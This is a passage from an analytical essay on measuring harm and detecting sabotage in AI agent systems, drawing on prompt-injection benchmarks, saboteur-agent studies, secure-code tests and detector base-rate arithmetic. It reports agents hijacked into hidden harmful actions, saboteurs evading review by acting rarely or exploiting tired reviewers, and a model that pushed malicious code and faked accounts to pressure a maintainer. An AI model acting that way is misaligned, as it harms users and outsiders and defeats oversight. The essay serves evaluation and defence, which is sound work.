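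The evidence better supports the paper's claim that routers are especially vulnerable. A router can send a whole question to the malicious model, whereas some other methods blend the models' predictions or parameters, which usually dilutes the malicious model's influence. CocoNot scores barely changed under the blending methods, but two of these methods scored much lower on other benchmarks. Contrasting the best and worst models reduced the score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 22.0%, and merging the models' parameters reduced the score on problems about graphs from 51.8% to 14.5%.

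### Two meanings of recovery

Two of these papers report that their defenses recover about 95% of performance, but they don't mean the same thing.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the lost score a defense recovered. One programming team normally solved 76.2% of HumanEval, but only 43.3% with a faulty agent. Adding an inspector and telling the agents to challenge each other's work raised the score to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The paper's abstract says the defense recovered 96.4% of the errors, but the calculation doesn't support that stronger claim, because a score can also recover through gains on tasks other than those the faulty agent caused the team to fail.

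Yang, Ding and colleagues instead divided the defended score by the normal score. In one of their examples, a router's CocoNot score fell from 56.8% to 36.8%, and a supervisor model raised it to 54.1%, which they count as 95% recovery. The same calculation gives 65% recovery with no defense at all. The supervisor restored 86.5% of the lost score.

Averaging again hides the weakest results. With one supervisor, the graph router's CocoNot score recovered only to 46.0%, three-quarters of its normal level, but its HumanEval score ended up 19% above normal. The plain average recovery across the five benchmarks in that test was 102%. The researchers do single out safety as an area where their defenses remain incomplete.

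### Teams with an honest majority

Osimi and Khoriaty reached a more reassuring conclusion with multiple-choice science questions from grade-school exams. A single GPT-4o mini model answered 90% correctly, and a team of two answered 92%. They then added saboteurs that argued for wrong answers, always with one more honest member than saboteurs. Accuracy stayed above 86%, and they describe such teams as inherently resistant to basic sabotage.

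The same results look worse as error rates. A team that used to get 8 questions in 100 wrong now gets up to 14 wrong, an increase of three-quarters. Accuracy is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the team still functions, while the error rate is more useful to someone who has to deal with the consequences of each mistake.

A multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses, and here the paper contradicts itself. The caption of its main results figure puts random guessing at 25%, since each question has four options. Elsewhere the text says that every team clearly beat a guessing baseline of 61%. The choice matters. If g is the share that a guesser gets right and a is a team's accuracy, then

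(a − g) / (1 − g)

measures how far the team has come from guessing (0) toward a perfect score (1). With g at 25%, a fall from 92% to 86% becomes a fall from 0.89 to 0.81. With g at 61%, it becomes a fall from 0.79 to 0.64, almost twice as large. For questions with four options, 25% is the natural figure, and the 61% is hard to explain.

The choice of baseline also affects Osimi and Khoriaty's most surprising claim, that team structure can soften the worst outcomes. A team with three saboteurs that didn't coordinate scored 20.27%, while a team of saboteurs that worked together smoothly scored below 8%. But 20.27% is below either guessing baseline, so a team that picked answers at random would have done better. I think the result shows that saboteurs can get in each other's way, but that this isn't much of a defense.

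The results still support a narrower finding, that these saboteurs seldom talked an honest majority out of the right answer. Every question counted the same, so the experiment can't show whether a saboteur that targeted only a few questions could get the majority to answer those wrong.

### Higher costs at the same accuracy

Some saboteurs can achieve their goals without making a team's answers wrong. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed one covert saboteur in teams of GPT-4o mini agents and tested them on six benchmarks under three team structures, with 100 questions for each combination. Three kinds of saboteur tried to spoil the team's answers, and their effects showed up fairly well in accuracy scores. One lowered a team's HumanEval score from 84% to 55%.

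The fourth kind of saboteur only tried to waste resources. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across the 18 combinations of benchmark and structure, and it rose in six of them. But the number of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge, increased in all 18, by between 15% and 83% and by 46% on average. In one structure, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 84% to 87% while token use grew by 53%.

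Wasting tokens is a mild harm compared with leaking files or breaking a payment system, but this is direct evidence of a saboteur achieving its goal with almost no effect on accuracy. A second column in the results was enough to reveal the sabotage.

The same study shows that accuracy can also be a poor guide to choosing defenses. Xie and colleagues found that removing the saboteur from the team helped on knowledge and arithmetic questions but lowered accuracy on HumanEval under all three structures, perhaps because the team was now one agent short. A designer who looked only at the HumanEval scores would therefore leave the saboteur in place.

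### Scoring the harm separately

A final output can also look right when something went wrong along the way. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), which studies ordinary teamwork failures rather than sabotage, tests for this directly, for example by checking whether a constraint given to one agent survives to the end of the chain. Huang and colleagues asked a team with a faulty member to program the game Snake. The game started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and pressing the left arrow sent it upward. A test that checked only whether the program ran would have passed the game.

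In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) used two measures instead of a single score. They simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents, let an outsider compromise one of them, and counted the runs that ended without a specified dangerous outcome. In a separate experiment, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions, to check whether a defense had made them too suspicious to be useful.

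Without a defense, 76.7% of runs avoided the dangerous outcome, and with the best defense 90% did. With 180 runs for each defense, dangerous outcomes fell from 42 to 18. The defenses also tended to make agents less cooperative, which the count of dangerous outcomes would not have shown. The test used older models and covered only one kind of disaster, but it measured harm, which none of the accuracy scores could do.

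Averages across models can also mislead. A weaker defense raised the share of safe runs across five models from 76.7% to 83.3%, but the share for GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable of the five, stayed at 50%.

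## Counting harmful outputs, and those that nobody notices

A tester can count harmful outputs directly instead of inferring damage from a fall in accuracy. Several AI systems change rank when researchers compare them this way. But a plain count treats harm that a reviewer stops the same as harm that reaches users, and that difference can determine which of two systems is safer.

### Separate scores for usefulness and security

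*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example of separate scoring, and CAISI's hijacking tests built on it. AgentDojo puts an agent into a simulated office, bank, travel service or messaging app and gives it one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing messages or paying a bill. In the attacked cases, some of what the agent reads contains instructions from an outsider. When the agent stops, one piece of code checks whether it did what the user wanted, and another checks whether the outsider's goal was achieved.

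This produces three scores:

- Usefulness without attack: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack: the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task.
- Attack success rate: the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

An agent that summarizes a user's messages correctly but also forwards them to a stranger can pass the usefulness check and fail the security check. The security score means little on its own, because an agent that never opens a message can't be misled by instructions in it. That agent would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but the other two scores would show that it is useless.

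Checks like these can find only the harm their designers thought to look for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. A score for solving the assigned task would not reflect any of this, since the people at risk had nothing to do with the test.

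### Code that works but is insecure

The clearest measurements of harm in work that passes come from programming, because a tester can attack the finished program and see what happens. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real security flaws. They removed the flawed code from each project, sometimes along with surrounding files, and had an agent rewrite it from a description that covered only what the program should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it was still vulnerable to a known attack on the old code.

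The researchers accepted a pair of tests only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both. The functional tests therefore can't distinguish the flawed code from the repaired code, and an agent that reproduces the original flaw gets a full functional score.

Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%, and the others managed 16.4% to 24.7%. For four of the models, the published figures are detailed enough to work out how much of the working code was insecure:

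| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6% | 75.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the lowest rate of working but insecure code per task of the four, at 55.6%, but only because it writes working code less often. Three-quarters of its working code is insecure, the same share as for GLM-5.3. A count of harmful outputs can therefore make a weak system look safer than it is, just as a small drop in accuracy can, unless the tester divides that count by the number of outputs somebody might use.

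Wu and colleagues then repeated the tests with one extra sentence that asked for secure code. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the number of tasks with working and secure code rose from 111 to 208, while the number with working code fell from 401 to 394. Judged by pass rate alone, the agent became slightly worse. The extra sentence helped Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 by similar amounts, but it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's secure results by only 1.1 percentage points.

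These rates don't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general. Every task comes from code where a programmer once made a security mistake, and the researchers favored difficult cases. On the other hand, the security tests check for only one known flaw per scenario, so code that passes them may contain others. The flaws were also ordinary mistakes, not sabotage. They would make deliberate flaws harder to recognize, because a reviewer who finds another working but insecure change on tasks like these has little reason to suspect malice.

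Other benchmarks have found the same gap, though its size depends on the tasks. In 2025, *BaxBench* tested models on writing the server side of web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the programs right, and on average the researchers could successfully attack about half of each model's correct programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 186 requests for new features in existing Python projects. The agent that most often wrote working code, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57.0% of the requests. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

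The gap can also be small. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested their own method, SecGent, which gives a model descriptions of likely security weaknesses and has it test and repair its code. On short, self-contained programming tasks, 92.1% of the results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 were both working and secure, so at most 7.9% were working but insecure. Claude Code, running the same model with instructions that stressed security, scored about 6% lower. A newer model, smaller tasks and explicit security guidance may all have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The result shows that a high functional score can go with good security, but a buyer would need the security score to know whether it does.

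Two agents with the same accuracy can differ a lot in security. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), a public ranking that extends the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, two agents that use the programming tool Cursor tie for first place, each producing working code on 84.9% of tasks. With GPT-5.5, 24.0% of the results are also secure, but with Claude Opus 4.6 only 11.2% are. A third agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tool Codex, scores 22 points lower than the Claude agent on working code but produces twice as much code that both works and is secure. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it has an interest in alarming results, but that doesn't obviously favor one of these agents over another.

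Comparing the security of two agents' working code can mislead, because the agents may have solved different tasks. An agent that solves only the easy tasks might also find them easier to secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared models only on tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure 30.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet's 18.3%, although Claude solved far more tasks overall. This method makes the comparison fairer but leaves few tasks to compare, since Gemini never solved more than 37 of the 186.

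Zhao and colleagues also had an agent list likely security risks before it wrote any code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, while the share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. A developer would drop the precaution if they went by accuracy but keep it if they counted secure results. Neither choice is clearly wrong, since some precautions do break things. Al Mamun and Uddin saw a model guard a program against a known attack so strictly that the program also rejected valid language settings.

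### How often and how badly agents break rules

Agents that issue refunds or change bookings can do harm that no test of a finished program would find. Rabanser and colleagues, whose reliability measures cover accidents and leave out attacks, had a language model read the full record of each task and list the rules the agent broke. From those lists they calculate two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation:

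compliance = (tasks with no violation) / N.

The harm score uses only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. With w as the severity of the worst breach in such a task, on their scale from 0.25 to 1,

harm score = 1 − (average w among tasks with a violation).

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Multiplying the violation rate by the average severity gives the expected severity per task, and the safety score is what remains:

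safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

An agent that commits the gravest kind of breach in 1% of its tasks has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, so its safety is 0.99. An agent that commits the mildest kind in 4% of its tasks has a compliance of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.75, and its safety is also 0.99. At an airline, the first agent might give one customer's private data to a stranger, while the second might make a handful of small billing errors. Combining the compliance and harm scores into a single safety score obscures this difference.

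The safety score also makes large differences look small. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the two agents ranked highest for reliability have safety scores of 0.99 and 0.97. The higher-scoring agent breaks a rule in about 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, and the other does so in about 6%, with an average severity of 0.53. The expected severity per task is therefore roughly six times as high for the agent that scores 0.97.

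Rabanser and colleagues call violations a "tail phenomenon" and treat safety as a separate requirement that no other strength can offset. Their overall reliability score averages only consistency, predictability and robustness. That score improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

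Despite this slow progress, the newest models in the study broke rules much less often than older ones. The overall score doesn't reflect this drop because it leaves safety out. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violations, and severe violations were rare.

A study of this size can also easily miss rare violations. The researchers ran each of 26 customer service tasks five times, for 130 runs per agent. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of doing something disastrous in each run, it would have a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰) of completing all of them without an incident.

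### Combined scores hide harm again

When researchers publish two scores, readers have to decide how much usefulness to trade for safety, and many researchers prefer to give a single ranking. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, produced one for teams of four agents in fields such as finance and healthcare. They ran 300 attack scenarios and 100 harmless tasks on ten models. In half of the scenarios, the attacker worked from outside the team, for example through the user's request or material the agents read. In the other half, one or more of the agents were hostile.

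Their Effective Robustness Score combines safety under attack with the share of harmless tasks completed. The published figures match the harmonic mean of the two, which for a safety score S and a usefulness score U is

combined score = 2SU / (S + U).

A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does, so a system can't reach a high score on usefulness alone. But the formula treats safety and usefulness alike, so a team with 20% safety and 60% usefulness scores 30%, the same as a team with 60% safety and 20% usefulness.

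This affected the published ranking. When the agents took turns in a fixed order, two of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Safety | Usefulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 18.9% | 68.9% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 54.5% | 17.0% | 25.9% |

Mixtral ranks higher than Gemini on the combined score, although its safety score is only about a third of Gemini's. A hospital should use neither team, because Mixtral's is dangerous and Gemini's is merely unhelpful, but the combined score alone doesn't show which is which. Kavathekar and colleagues do report all three figures. A buyer who needs a single ranking could set a minimum safety score and rank the systems that meet it by usefulness, which is in effect what Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

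The definition of a successful attack can also hide harm. When two agents on a team colluded, their attack succeeded in at most 16% of scenarios for 29 of the 30 combinations of model and team structure tested in the AutoGen framework. In several of the attacks counted as failures, though, one colluding agent completed its malicious task and only its partner failed, so some harm had still occurred.

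### Harm that takes effect

Most organizations put some kind of check between an agent's output and the outside world. What matters to users is how much harm gets past it, and the undetected harm rate measures this:

undetected harm rate = harmful output rate × share of harmful outputs missed.

The invented systems A and B show how much the second factor can matter. Each handled 10,000 code changes with a saboteur among its code-writing models.

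| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Harmful changes that passed the tests | 40 | 200 |
| Harmful output rate | 0.40% | 2.00% |
| Harmful changes that review missed | 30 | 1 |
| Share missed | 75% | 0.5% |
| Undetected harm rate | 0.30% | 0.01% |

System A still looks better when a tester counts harmful changes, since it produces only a fifth as many as B. But B looks better once the tester accounts for review, because users receive 30 harmful changes from A and one from B. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If missed changes occur independently, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap, with B's ending at about 0.06% and A's starting at about 0.20%.

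The raw harm rate still matters because it shows how heavily a system depends on its review. If B's review missed 15% of the harmful changes instead of 0.5%, 30 of them would get through, as many as in A. If both systems lost their review, B would be five times as harmful. A cautious buyer might choose B and then spend money to make sure its review never lapses.

The share missed has to be calculated from harmful outputs alone. Only 40 of A's 10,000 changes are harmful, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.6% of the time and miss every harmful change. The harmful outputs also have to be sabotage rather than honest mistakes. A reviewer who catches 95% of honest programmers' mistakes might not catch 95% of a saboteur's changes, because the saboteur can concentrate on whatever the reviewer handles worst.

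A harmful output counts as caught only if someone detects it before it takes effect. If an agent wires money to a criminal and the bank can't reverse the payment, discovering the transfer a month later doesn't undo the harm. A later discovery may still limit further damage, and a tester can record it separately.

The undetected harm rate, like the harmful output rate, weights every harmful output equally, so B's single missed change could in principle do more harm than all 30 of A's. Conditional value at risk addresses this problem. The undetected harm rate also doesn't count the detector's false alarms, so a review that rejected every change would have a rate of zero.

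### Dangerous undetected failures in engineering

Engineers who design safety equipment have used a similar measure for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides a device's failures into safe and dangerous ones, then divides each group by whether the device's own diagnostics detect them. If a valve that should shut off gas in an emergency closes for no reason, the plant loses production but nobody is in danger, so the failure is safe. If the valve sticks open, the failure is dangerous because gas will keep flowing in an emergency.

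Diagnostics that report the stuck valve turn this into a dangerous detected failure, and operators can repair the valve or stop the plant. Without a report, everything appears normal until somebody tests the valve or needs it. The standard's measure of how well the diagnostics work is their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they detect. If a device has dangerous failures at a rate λ, then

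rate of dangerous undetected failures = λ × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

This has the same form as the undetected harm rate. An undetected failure lasts until the next full inspection, and on average it begins halfway between two inspections. If inspections take place every T hours, the probability that the valve is secretly out of order at a random moment is therefore roughly

(rate of dangerous undetected failures) × T / 2.

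Suppose a valve has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect 90% of them, which leaves one undetected failure per million hours. With one inspection a year (every 8,760 hours), the valve will spend about 0.44% of the time broken without anyone knowing. Without diagnostics, the figure would be about 4.4%. Inspecting the valve twice as often would halve both figures.

The same reasoning applies to an agent system whose owner audits it from time to time. If a component turns hostile and nobody notices, the harm accumulates until the next audit, so the interval between audits matters as well as the quality of the daily review.

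The comparison is limited because the standard uses these rates for random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. It handles design mistakes mainly through requirements for how engineers develop and check a system. Unlike a worn part, a saboteur can favor failures that the diagnostics miss. If it does, diagnostic coverage measured on random faults would be too optimistic. Brown and Cox gave the same reason for not treating attackers like earthquakes.

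### A competition that scored harm and the reply together

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that required most attackers to do harm without the user finding out. The company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents through emails, web pages, code and other material that the agents read during ordinary work. The competition covered 13 models in 41 scenarios.

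In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of that action or of the attack. A program verified the action, and a language model judged the reply. Seven scenarios required only the action, and two required only a suitable reply. In one scenario, the harmful action was to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

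After removing duplicates, the organizers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of all submissions. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) that counted toward the final results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in each of the 37.

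The results also let us roughly split the success rate into the rate of harmful actions and the share of them that went unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The paper also reports that about 53% of its results passed both the check on the action and the check on the reply. It doesn't state the denominator, but 16% × 53% is about 8.5%, which matches the model's overall success rate, so the 53% is probably the share of harmful actions that the reply didn't reveal. The success rate is then a kind of undetected harm rate, where the detector is a user who reads only the final reply.

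On this reading, models differed both in how often they took the harmful action and in how often their replies concealed it. Among the three Claude models, the reply concealed 41.9% of harmful actions by Haiku 4.5, 37.1% by Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% by Opus 4.5. The overall attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku and 0.5% for Opus. Dividing these rates by the concealed shares suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in about 3% of attempts and Opus in about 2%, so much of Opus's advantage came from replies that revealed the attack. A model can do better on one factor and worse on the other. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack successfully than its Nova 1 Premier, even though its replies concealed a larger share of its harmful actions.

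Participants' choice of submissions probably distorts this division. The judges scored only submissions, and someone who saw an agent take the harmful action and then tell the user about it had little reason to submit that attempt. The true share of attempts that led to a harmful action may therefore be higher than 16% for Gemini, and the share that went unnoticed may be lower than 53%. The overall success rate is less affected, because participants had good reason to submit attempts that appeared to meet both conditions.

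These figures also do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the competition's conditions favored the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. The organizers had also asked developers to switch off the separate filters that usually screen for attacks, which left the user as the only safeguard. Users can inspect an agent's record of its actions, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that many could do so effectively, because these records are long and complex.

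### Estimating what everybody missed

Unlike the competition's organizers, the owner of a working system doesn't know which action to look for and has no list of the harmful outputs that nobody noticed. In the example of systems A and B, the owners would know only that their reviews had caught 10 harmful changes in A and 199 in B. On that evidence, B looks about twenty times as dangerous, and its owner might replace it even though it is the better system.

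One solution is to plant known faults and count how many the review finds. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software testing in the early 1970s. Airports use the same idea when they project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage and record how many the screeners notice. If reviewers catch c of the P planted faults, their catch rate is about c / P. If they also catch R real ones, then

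estimated number missed = R × (P − c) / c.

Suppose the owner of A plants 100 harmful changes, ready to withdraw any that the review misses, and the review catches 25. The estimated number of real harmful changes missed is then 10 × 75 / 25 = 30, which is correct. If the owner of B plants 200 and the review catches 199, the estimate is 199 × 1 / 199 = 1, also correct. These estimates rank the two systems correctly, even though the original counts were misleading.

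Real estimates would rarely be this neat. With 25 of 100 planted changes caught, the 95% confidence interval for A's catch rate runs from about 17% to 34%. Given ten real catches, that corresponds to between 19 and 47 missed changes. The number of real catches also depends on luck, and planting more changes would narrow the interval for the catch rate without reducing that uncertainty.

The method's main assumption is that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful when the real ones come from a saboteur. If A's review caught 25% of the planted changes but only 10% of the saboteur's, its ten real catches would mean that the saboteur had made 100 harmful changes and the review had missed 90, three times the estimate of 30. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum, unless the planted faults are at least as well hidden as the saboteur's. Planting faults of varying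 difficulty helps, because it shows how quickly the catch rate falls as faults become harder to find.

Known faults can also expose a detector that doesn't work. When Wu and colleagues examined existing security tests for their coding tasks, they found that many searched the program's text instead of running it, so a flawed program could sometimes pass if its comments contained the right words. For every scenario, they therefore pasted the lines of the repair into the original flawed code as comments and required their own tests to reject the result.

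A second, independent review gives another estimate without planting any harmful changes. Suppose one review catches 20 harmful changes, another catches 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second review has then found half of what the first one caught. If it also found half of all harmful changes, there are about 30, of which the two reviews together caught 25. But reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult cases, especially if both are copies of one model. Their catches then overlap more than those of independent reviewers would, and the estimate comes out too low.

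When a review has caught no real harm, the formula for planted faults gives an estimate of zero missed, whatever the catch rate. But a clean record is stronger evidence of no harm when the catch rate is higher. A's review catches a quarter of harmful changes, so it has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of missing ten out of ten, and a clean record from it would be compatible with ten harmful changes having already reached users. B's review misses only one harmful change in 200, so a clean record from it would be good evidence that there were none.

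## Judging a detector by its false alarms

The undetected harm rate ignores false alarms, so a fair test of a detector (a person, program or model that flags suspicious outputs) has to count both false alarms and catches. Researchers have often combined the two into accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector labels correctly. When harm is rare, this average fails in the same way as task accuracy.

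### Ten harmful outputs in 10,000

Suppose an agent system produces 10,000 outputs, of which ten are harmful. A detector that never flags anything labels 9,990 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Another detector flags 99% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. On average, its results look like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
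| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |

Its accuracy is (9.9 + 9,890.1) / 10,000 = 99.0%. This is lower than the accuracy of the detector that finds no harm, even though this detector finds almost all of it.

The table also shows that only 9.9 of the 109.8 alerts, or 9%, are real. Statisticians call this share the precision. If a share b of outputs is harmful (the base rate), and the detector flags a share d of harmful outputs and a share f of harmless ones, then

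precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 here, so precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Perfect detection would leave precision at 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

A precision of 9% may still be acceptable. If checking an output takes ten minutes, reviewing the 110 alerts would take about 18 hours, while reading all 10,000 outputs would take almost 1,700. That could be worthwhile for a payment system. The same precision would be less acceptable if the detector blocked outputs automatically, because the system would then lose 1% of its honest work.

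Precision also depends on the base rate, which a saboteur controls. If the saboteur makes one harmful change in every 10,000 instead of ten, only about 1% of the alerts are real. A saboteur can therefore make a detector's alerts less believable by acting less often, without having to evade the detector.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Most automatic detectors give each output a suspicion score, and the owner chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It starts at 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everything. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line between those two points.

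Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful output gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on a single threshold. But it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high for any reviewer to tolerate.

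Two hypothetical detectors, X and Y, both have an AUC of 0.75. Detector X gives its highest scores to half of the harmful outputs and scores everything else at random. Detector Y gives its lowest scores to half of the harmless outputs and scores everything else at random.

Suppose reviewers can handle about ten false alarms in 10,000 outputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, X catches half of the harmful outputs and Y catches 0.2%. Y can still clear half of the harmless outputs without missing any harmful ones, but reviewers then have to read the other 5,000.

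A tester can avoid this confusion by first deciding how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, then reporting the share of harm the detector catches within that limit. This measure is called detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

### Rare intrusions and frequent alarms

Security researchers met the base-rate problem decades ago in intrusion detection, which searches a network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. The formula for precision gives these results:

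| False-alarm rate | Real alerts if the detector finds every attack record | Real alerts if it finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |

Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, based on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false, but nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He found that several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than this requirement, although a few came close to meeting it.

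The same arithmetic makes a lack of alerts look reassuring. In Axelsson's network, a record that triggers no alert is harmless at least 99.998% of the time, even if the detector finds no attacks. The detector's quality barely affects this figure, because almost every record is harmless.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts it would take to check a detector's false alarms. One organization received 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check roughly twelve an hour, so each shift would need almost 37,000 analysts. This calculation treats every flagged packet as a separate case, and grouping duplicates could greatly reduce the work. Erbacher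 replies that researchers often say most false alarms are easy to dismiss but never test this claim.

The unit that a detector judges matters just as much for agents, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per step is very different from one of 1% per change. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to make one code change, and a detector has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless step. If these errors are independent, about 63% of harmless changes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will trigger at least one alert.

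The term "false alarm rate" can mislead because papers define it differently. Erbacher found that some use it for the share of harmless events flagged, others for the share of alerts that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the first table, the rate is 1% under the first definition and 91% under the second. One survey compared figures from several papers as if they had all been calculated the same way.

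Axelsson's arithmetic applies unchanged to sabotage because it doesn't depend on why harm is rare. Measured detection rates are harder to apply. Axelsson warned that skilled intruders would learn what a commercial detector flags and vary their methods, and noted that detection rates in one large evaluation fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks.

A saboteur can also exploit tired reviewers. Axelsson repeats the old security advice that burglars should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A test of a detector should therefore include its reviewers and give them a realistic number of false alerts, or it will overestimate how much harm they stop.

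### Choosing the wrong measure in security research

The problem persisted after more than a decade of warnings. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three, and more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures.

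The researchers then repeated some of the experiments, including one on Drebin, a method for detecting malicious Android apps. In the first test, the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. In the second, all the apps came from Google's store. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps it missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one, so accuracy depended mostly on how Drebin classified the harmless ones. Drebin had apparently learned, in part, to recognize which store an app came from.

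Another experiment is closer to code review. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in short pieces of code. Arp and colleagues compared it with a simple statistical classifier and with a combination of standard models that software had selected automatically:

| Detector | AUC | Flaws found at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Simple classifier | 0.986 | 96.3% |
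| Automatically selected models | 0.982 | 89.4% |

VulDeePecker and the simple classifier have almost the same AUC, but VulDeePecker misses 18.2% of the flaws and the simple classifier misses only 3.7%. The automatically selected models have the lowest AUC but still find more flaws than VulDeePecker.

Even the best of these results would mean little in ordinary use. About 26% of the code samples contained a flaw, and at that base rate around 92% of the simple classifier's alerts would be real. If only ten outputs in 10,000 were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 300 alerts, of which 3% would be real. The samples also had accidental quirks, such as certain memory buffer sizes that appeared almost only in safe code. VulDeePecker seems to have relied on such clues, which a saboteur has no reason to leave in place.

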